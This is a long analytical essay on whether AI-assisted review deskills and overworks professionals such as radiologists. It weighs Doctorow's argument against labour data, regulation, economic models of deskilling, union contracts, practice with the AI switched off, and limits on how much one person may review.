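The workload did not fall either. In November 2026, *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) still described a shortage of radiologists and growing numbers of scans. Issue Number One (2026), a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, reported in May that AI was not easing heavy workloads fast enough, partly because new algorithms need so much oversight. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist quoted in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), says detection software can even slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are false.

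Jobs have grown partly because radiologists do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. That figure may overstate how much of the job is safe from AI. A reader's comment on the article points out that the study counted meals and personal time as working time, and included teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't perform.

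Demand also grows when scans become faster. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and nobody lost their job. In the United States, scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases use so much that total demand for the inputs rises.

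Doctorow accepts much of this. In the Democracy Now! interview, he said radiologists were in short supply and had a lot of market power, so they might not end up as the pitch describes. Some had told him they could dictate how their hospitals used AI. Hospitals have not made the mass dismissals he describes, but this does not refute his claim about what AI companies would like to sell.

### Rules that require a radiologist

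Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. The US Food and Drug Administration separates software that assists a doctor from software that works alone. A licensed physician must still read the scan when the software is assistive. Autonomous tools must meet a much higher standard, and have to reject images that are blurry or outside their scope. One of the few to pass, IDx-DR, checks for diabetic eye disease in adults not previously diagnosed with it.

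Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one policy is labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". The company that sells IDx-DR gets around these exclusions by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics have followed the instructions.

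These rules require somebody to sign, but a signature requirement does not by itself limit how many scans one person may sign for. The rules could make Doctorow's arrangement more attractive to a cost-cutting hospital, because having an overworked radiologist sign may be the cheapest legal way to automate. The shortage of radiologists is a better protection, because a radiologist who dislikes the pace can work elsewhere.

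Workers in other fields have less protection. In programming, for example, no law requires a licensed person to approve each piece of code. Machines make 94% of decisions about removing content at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, according to Works in Progress. Snap and Block, two technology companies, have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, though a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

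In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first EU clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms turn out to be normal (Pixel Magazine, 2026, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*). The AI will clear fewer than that, because it passes anything not clearly normal to at least one radiologist. Even so, the growth in radiologists' jobs up to 2026 came almost entirely before AI could legally replace them on any large group of scans.

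### When automation makes expertise more valuable

Clearing the easy mammograms could help or hurt radiologists. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation can raise or lower the value of a worker's knowledge, depending on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If it removes the expert tasks, less skilled people can do the remaining work, so more people can enter the occupation and pay falls.

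Autor and Thompson tested this on four decades of changes in American occupations. Computers removed mostly simple tasks from the work of accounting clerks, who became fewer and better paid. They removed more of the expert tasks from the work of inventory clerks, whose numbers grew while their pay fell. Separately from these effects, automating any task can reduce employment because it leaves less work to do.

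By this reasoning, Vara's system should make radiologists' expertise more valuable, because it leaves them the difficult images. But Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) reports breast radiologist Wendie Berg's warning that autonomous AI could change pay sharply, because employers increasingly pay breast radiologists by the amount of work they record. A radiologist who loses hundreds of quick readings and keeps the slow ones could work just as hard for less money, unless the employer changes the rates.

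In Doctorow's arrangement, the AI takes over the diagnosis, which is the expert task, and the worker approves it. An employer who thinks approval is easy will look for cheaper people to do it. Doctorow objects that careful checking takes as much expertise as the original work. If he is right, the wage for the job will fall even though it needs as much skill as before.

### Paying to keep a worker in practice

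An employer may have a selfish reason to preserve that skill. Singh and colleagues built an economic model of a firm whose AI is better than its worker but sometimes fails completely, so that the worker has to take over. In each of two periods, the firm decides how much of the work to route through the worker. Involving the worker more reduces output while the AI is running, but a worker who is left out loses skill.

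Suppose that a firm has 1,000 tasks a year. The AI does 90% of its tasks correctly when it is running, and the worker does 70% correctly alone. This year the AI is out of action for 200 tasks. These numbers are invented, but they follow the model's equations:

1. On the other 800 tasks, involving the worker fully lowers the success rate from 90% to 88%. The firm loses 16 correct tasks.
2. By next year, a worker who has been fully involved can do 72% of tasks correctly alone. One who has only stood by can do 62%.
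3. If the AI fails on 200 tasks again next year, the practised worker gets 144 of them right and the unpractised one 124. The firm gains 20 correct tasks.

Keeping the worker in practice gains four tasks overall, and is worthwhile if those four are worth more than the higher pay that a more skilled worker can command. But if a better AI fails on only 100 tasks next year, practice gains just 10 tasks and still costs 16, so the firm lets the skill fade. Leaving out pay and the lower value of future income, the firm invests in practice when:

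$$\pi_2\,(s_{\text{practised}} - s_{\text{unpractised}}) > \delta\,(1-\pi_1)(\alpha_1 - s_1)$$

Here π is the chance that the AI fails in each year, *s* is the share of tasks the worker does correctly alone, α is the share the AI does correctly when it is running, and δ is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result (0.1 in the example). Next year's AI capability does not appear in the formula because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is not running. Even an AI that did 95% of tasks correctly would not change the decision.

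Greater reliability also makes skill harder to maintain, because the AI's failures give the worker practice, as failures did in Bainbridge's control rooms. In the example, the worker has to take part in 80% of the work to avoid losing skill when the AI fails 20% of the time, and in 89% when it fails 10% of the time.

In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they improve fastest and their pay rises least as they improve. Singh and colleagues then let workers choose between two firms that pay the same wage, so firms can compete only on how much the job teaches. Extra skill is worth most to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, and involving them reduces output only slightly. Firms may therefore shift practice towards these workers and away from beginners. If workers care little about what a job teaches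 them, firms invest less in their skills than they would if nobody could leave, because workers who quit take their skills with them.

The model counts against the idea that cost-cutting employers will always let their workers' skills decay. In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they were already seeing deskilling, so many employers are at least aware of the danger. But the worker in the model has an easier job than Doctorow's radiologist, because a complete AI failure is obvious, while the radiologist has to notice mistakes made by an AI that is running normally. The firm in the model also considers only its own revenue and wages. If a patient bears some of the harm from an error, the firm will invest less in skill than the patient would want.

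### Why it may be hard to go back

An employer or profession that regrets relying on AI may no longer have the skills to stop. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models this with a population whose members work either with or without AI. Practice gradually raises a person's skill towards a maximum, and using AI lets it fall towards zero. From time to time, each person compares earnings with somebody else and tends to copy whoever earns more.

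Suppose a fully skilled expert's work is worth 100. A population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 100. Once everyone relies on AI, they keep using it even if the value of AI-assisted work drops to 50, although their work would be worth 100 if they were still experts. With the model's default settings, the population returns to independent work only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 32.

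The gap exists because a person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill. If people reconsider their choice once a year on average, then under the default settings someone who stops using AI regains 18% of full skill after one year and 63% after five. Few of their peers will copy them in the early years, and they may go back to AI themselves. The threshold for returning to work without AI depends on how fast people relearn the skill, not on how fast they lost it. Temporarily low prices can therefore leave a population dependent on AI after prices rise again.

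In Lambiotte's model, AI-assisted work has the same value whoever does it, so nobody supervises the AI. People in the model consider only their current earnings, whereas a company could plan ahead, pay for retraining or hire experts from elsewhere. The model also assumes that using AI erodes skill, but the evidence for this among experienced workers is mixed. If the loss is small or quickly reversed, going back to working without AI would be much easier.

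### The bubble

Doctorow believes that AI prices are artificially low because investors are subsidising them. In the December 2025 lecture, he explains the subsidy by saying that investors pay more for companies they expect to grow. They pay about $36 for each dollar of Amazon's earnings, for example, compared with $10 for the retailer Target's. Technology companies that already dominate their markets have little room left to grow, so they need to give investors a new reason to expect growth. On his account, the reason they give is that AI will replace highly paid workers, and employers and AI companies will share the money saved on wages.

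In June 2026 he put the industry's total spending at $1.4 trillion and its annual revenue at no more than $50 billion, and said each new customer increased its losses. Comparing several years of spending with one year of revenue exaggerates the gap, but by his account the industry spent $700 billion in the latest year alone, 14 times its revenue. He expects most AI companies to fail and most of the largest models to disappear.

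Investors may well have overpaid for AI shares, but this does not follow from Doctorow's account of work. A hospital could overload its last radiologist whatever the shares cost. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Doctorow's book cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found 95% of commercial AI deployments had no measurable effect on profits. If that pattern continued, employers would have little reason to keep replacing people with AI. The arrangement he describes would spread furthest if AI saved employers money, but then AI companies would also have paying customers, making it less likely that investors had overpaid.

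Doctorow answers that a salesman can convince an employer to buy an AI that cannot do the job. Employers do make such mistakes, and by the time they notice, the experienced staff may have gone. He warns that companies will be unable to rehire most of them when the AI disappears in a crash, which resembles the trap in Lambiotte's model. But a crash might not remove the AI. In the sales pitch, the AI company could nearly double its $10 million fee before it used up the hospital's savings on wages. Higher prices would end cheap uses of AI long before they stopped employers from replacing expensive professionals. Doctorow also expects free models that run on ordinary computers to survive the crash.

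Miessler thinks this kind of forecast does harm, because people who hear that AI will blow over may not bother to learn it. He compares it to telling people in the 1980s and 1990s not to worry about computers. The comparison is a little unfair to Doctorow, who expects useful tools to remain. It is fairer as a criticism of his argument that AI cannot do people's jobs because it is a "word-guessing program".

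AI can now do large parts of some skilled jobs. Singh and colleagues report that AI writes about three quarters of new code at Google, up from half in late 2025. Engineers still approve it, so many of them now do the reviewing that Doctorow describes. But the code is now too good to fit his claim that employers buy AI only because a salesman has fooled them.

### If AI needs no supervisor

Some tasks are already losing their human supervisor. When Vara's system clears a mammogram alone, no radiologist checks the image or can be blamed for a missed cancer, so Doctorow's premises about checking and blame no longer apply to it. Responsibility moves to the hospital or the software's maker, as it did when the maker of IDx-DR promised to cover the system's errors. Skill loss also matters less, though a hospital would still need people who could read mammograms if the system failed or its maker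 withdrew it.

Human supervision of AI is likely to end one task at a time, so a radiologist could no longer have to check the easy images and still have too little time for the hard ones. Doctorow's argument would still apply to tasks where AI is good enough to sell but a person must check its output.

For the rest, the main issue becomes displacement. Faster scanning created work for radiologists in the 2000s because they still had to read every additional scan. Scans that AI clears by itself add nothing to their work, however many doctors order. The growth in radiologists' jobs since 2016 is therefore poor evidence about what happens once AI can work alone.

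Doctorow acknowledges in the lecture that an AI able to do people's jobs "would still be a problem", because society would have to decide what to do about the unemployed. It would also weaken his political strategy, which depends on an alliance between workers and the public. He imagines a cancer patient who sympathises with radiologists but would accept all 32,000 in America losing their jobs if nobody ever had to go without a scan again. He replies that the AI's work will be worse. If it is better, patients and radiologists no longer want the same thing, and radiologists would have to argue for retraining or an income on grounds of fairness.

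## What could keep workers skilled and in charge?

Doctorow proposes a political remedy, in which workers bargain collectively over AI so that employers have less to gain from using it against them. Doctors, aviation regulators and software designers have proposed narrower measures that don't address employers' motives but are meant to help people stay in practice or check a machine's work more carefully.

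### Bargaining over AI

Doctorow's model is the contract that the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won in 2023 after a 148-day strike. It addresses his first premise, that employers buy AI to cut labour costs. Suppose a studio has a chatbot write a screenplay and then hires a writer to fix it. Rewriting normally pays less than writing a new script, but according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the studio must treat that person as the screenplay's first writer and cannot pay the lower rewrite fee. The studio must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives to writers. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require them to use it.

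Doctorow emphasised in *How the Writers Guild sunk AI's ship* that the Writers Guild contract lets studios use AI but bans them from paying writers less when they do. He argued that a studio that can't save money on writers has no reason to spend millions on AI licences.

The limited evidence fits Doctorow's prediction. The union's magazine, Written By, reports that the union met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to write scripts or assigning writers to AI-generated material. But the union has an interest in its contract looking effective, and studios had other reasons to hold back. One, which Doctorow gives in *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, is that the US Copyright Office treats AI-created work as public domain, so a studio could not stop anyone from copying a chatbot's script. The scripts may also have been too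 poor to use.

The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, adds little on AI. According to the WGA summary, it keeps the 2023 terms and requires studios to tell the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the contract doesn't guarantee any. Fortune (2023) reported that the 2023 deal did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they own. The AI terms also don't stop a studio from hiring fewer writers if each one chooses to use AI and works faster.

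Other unions have won a say in whether employers adopt an AI tool. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, a union of journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. At Politico, unionised reporters forced management into arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools that the union had not approved, and management dismantled them. At ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft, management must notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI. These terms give workers more say over the tools, but Axios mentions none that limits how much AI output one person has to review.

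Most American workers have no such contract. Unions represent 11.2% of them overall, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Programmers, who already review a lot of AI-written code, are therefore among the least protected.

Doctorow wants to fill this gap with "sectoral bargaining", in which workers negotiate with every employer in an industry at once. American unions have few legal ways to make employers bargain as a group, but employers may still agree to do so. Doctorow therefore overstates the law when he says the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 outlawed sectoral bargaining for most workers. In the Red Pepper interview, he says the approach could also protect truck drivers, data entry clerks and translators.

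The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also proposes sectoral bargaining and boards that would set standards for an industry. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* favours the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Offer of Sectoral Bargaining Is a Trick* warns union leaders against accepting a new legal category of worker in exchange for sectoral bargaining, because workers' power comes from their ability to strike.

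Bargaining has drawbacks for both sides. The writers went without most of their pay for nearly five months, and a duty to negotiate first delays good tools as well as bad ones. A union could have delayed the AI used in Sweden's breast-screening trial, which found more cancers with far fewer readings by radiologists.

People who choose to use AI can still get out of practice, so control over a tool does not keep them skilled. But their expertise may help them keep that control. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), Doctorow describes expertise as a lasting source of power for people without much money. If he is right, workers will get better terms by bargaining before they lose their expertise.

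### Practising with the AI off

Doctorow's fourth premise is that checking work without doing it erodes skill. If so, the obvious remedy is for workers to keep doing some of the work without AI. Colonoscopy specialists have discussed this remedy in the most detail.

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, gives the official position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Doctors should have basic competence in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, and should learn about automation bias. Clinics should monitor results such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI, and may consider removing it if it has unwanted effects. A "washout" period without AI might also be necessary to see how using it has affected doctors' own ability. The curriculum does not prescribe regular practice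 without AI.

At least 90% of the experts who voted agreed with each of the six formal statements, but they had no prospective studies to rely on. They also made no recommendation about whether trainees should start with AI or learn the basic skills first.

Monitoring is hard because detection rates vary by chance. A clinic would need roughly 800 colonoscopies before AI and another 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, about the size of the Polish one. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before AI arrived, and at that rate one doctor would take almost five years to do 800. Monitoring can therefore reveal a decline across a large clinic, but it will usually miss one in an individual doctor.

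Two letters responding to Budzyń and colleagues propose regular sessions with the AI off. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend these sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues do not limit them to trainees, and suggest holding them during routine work or on a simulator. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. They think doctors can safely practise some tasks less only if hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

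No trial has tested these proposals, and the existing studies have mixed results. The Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if they did lose skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and showed no decline.

Routine examinations with the AI off may be poor training, because doctors rarely find out about the polyps they miss. Recorded examinations with known answers would give them that feedback and let a hospital compare doctors on identical cases.

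Recordings also put no patient at risk. If AI caused the difference between the Polish doctors' later results with and without it, switching it off would lead them to miss adenomas in about three more patients per hundred examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that many observational studies found no benefit from AI, and if there is none, switching it off would not harm patients.

Aviation regulators have given advice of this kind for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage hand-flying in suitable conditions and to include it in training, and the European regulator issued similar guidance. Airlines did not have to follow this advice. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the agency was not well positioned to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

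There is some evidence that practice helps keep workers skilled. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and found that recent practice mattered more than long experience. They compared pilots whose jobs already gave them different amounts of practice, so the study did not test the official advice.

Hand-flying may also be the wrong thing to practise. The pilots in Casner's study had more trouble keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults than flying by hand, and practising hand-flying only partly trains those weaker skills. By the same reasoning, programmers who review AI-written code would gain more from looking for bugs without AI help than from writing routine code.

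### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Employers can also build practice into the job by having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. The worker still does the task and has an independent answer to compare with the AI's. Going by the mock-juror experiments, the worker may also face less blame for a mistake. The Swedish trial partly did this by hiding the AI's marks until the end of a reading.

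In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested how judging X-rays before seeing the AI's advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They also considered its advice less useful. Committing to an answer first may make people more independent without making them more accurate. If the AI is usually right, disagreeing with it more often could introduce more errors than it prevents.

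Some software makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked about 200 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to make it healthier. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to request it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and workers with a quota would probably like the delays even less. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

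Errors remain rare under both approaches. Weapons are also rare in airport bags, so security systems insert pictures of them into X-rays of real bags. In a 2007 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of training with frequent targets and feedback on each answer. The volunteers then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again, but they raised more false alarms. An employer could similarly plant known errors in an AI's output and count how many its reviewers catch. That would provide some of the evidence that Green wants from agencies before they rely on human oversight.

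The main drawback of having workers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is the time it takes. Fogliato and colleagues found that recording a provisional judgement did not make the task longer, but everyone in their experiment was examining the X-rays anyway. An employer who wants one person to approve hundreds of AI diagnoses a day would lose most of the savings if that person had to judge each case first.

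### Giving people and AI separate tasks

Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol think that radiologists should stop sharing so many judgements with AI. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. He and Topol propose three ways to divide the work:

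- AI does the first part, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital sorts the cases, leaving some entirely to AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both.

A hospital could vary whether AI or the doctor reviews a scan first. For example, a trauma centre might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but have the doctor go first when teaching trainees, who need the practice.

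The proposal fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people working with AI often do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Sorting the cases also leaves fewer for a person to check and makes problems more common among them. If AI could correctly clear half of the images in Swedish breast screening, the cancer rate among the rest would rise from about five to about ten in 1,000. But cancers would still be rare, and no radiologist would see any that the AI had wrongly cleared.

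The first option has a similar weakness. If the AI leaves something important out of the patient's history, the radiologist may have no reason to look for it. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and what happens to patients, and for a way to certify AI systems for clinical use. Their editorial presents a framework without trial results, and hospitals would have to pay for the pilots and reorganise their work before they knew whether the changes helped.

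### Limits on how much one person checks

The most direct answer to Doctorow's second premise is to limit how much one person may check. American cervical cancer screening has had such a rule for decades. In 1988, Congress passed a law to tighten laboratory standards after newspapers reported the year before that overworked staff were missing cancers. Its regulations let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes a slide. Laboratories must also set each screener's own limit based on performance and reassess it at least every six months.

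Regulators later decided how to count slides that a machine had already examined. In one widely used system, a computer picks out 22 areas of each slide for a person to look at. If the person looks only at those areas, the slide counts as half a slide, so the daily limit doubles to 200, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each.

The legal limit may be too high to protect accuracy. In a small study published in 2010, Elsheikh and colleagues found that screeners using the system became significantly less accurate when they went above 100 slides a day. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 a day by the official count. The 2010 study is some of the closest evidence for Doctorow's second premise, because the screeners were reviewing what a machine had selected and did worse when they had to hurry.

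California regulates the pace of warehouse work. Since 2022, large warehouses have had to tell workers their quotas in writing, and they may not set quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give that notice at two warehouses. Amazon contested the fine and denied having fixed quotas. The law may prevent the worst pressure, but workers who get all their breaks can still be injured by working too fast.

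Limits on how much each worker may review do the most harm where skilled workers are scarce. If a hospital has 1,000 scans a day and eight radiologists who may each read 100, its backlog grows by 200 scans a day. Some patients would be better off with a hurried reading than a careful one weeks later. A limit can also become outdated as AI improves, so regulators would need to keep measuring how many errors reviewers miss at different speeds.

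### When a skill is not worth preserving

All of these measures require spending time or money on human abilities, which may be wasteful if the machine is reliable. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators. Few people would pay accountants to practise long division, because a calculator hardly ever fails, is cheap to replace, and does not require its user to judge whether each answer is right.

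AI often fails at least one of these tests. The accounting firm that stopped using its fixed-asset software had no easy backup because its staff no longer understood the work. A radiologist who approves an AI's diagnoses needs the skill to judge whether they are right every working day, even if the AI rarely breaks down. If that skill fades, the employer can no longer count the radiologist as a safeguard.

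The case for letting workers lose a skill is stronger when AI does the task alone. If Vara's system stopped working for a day, the normal mammograms it would have cleared could wait. A scan for a suspected brain bleed could not, so a hospital that used AI alone for those scans would still need a practiced radiologist available at all hours. For the mammograms, a small group of experts could audit the AI and train others if necessary, which would cost much less than keeping everyone in practice.

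The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which uses the positions of the stars, in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was much easier. It resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy kept teaching it throughout.
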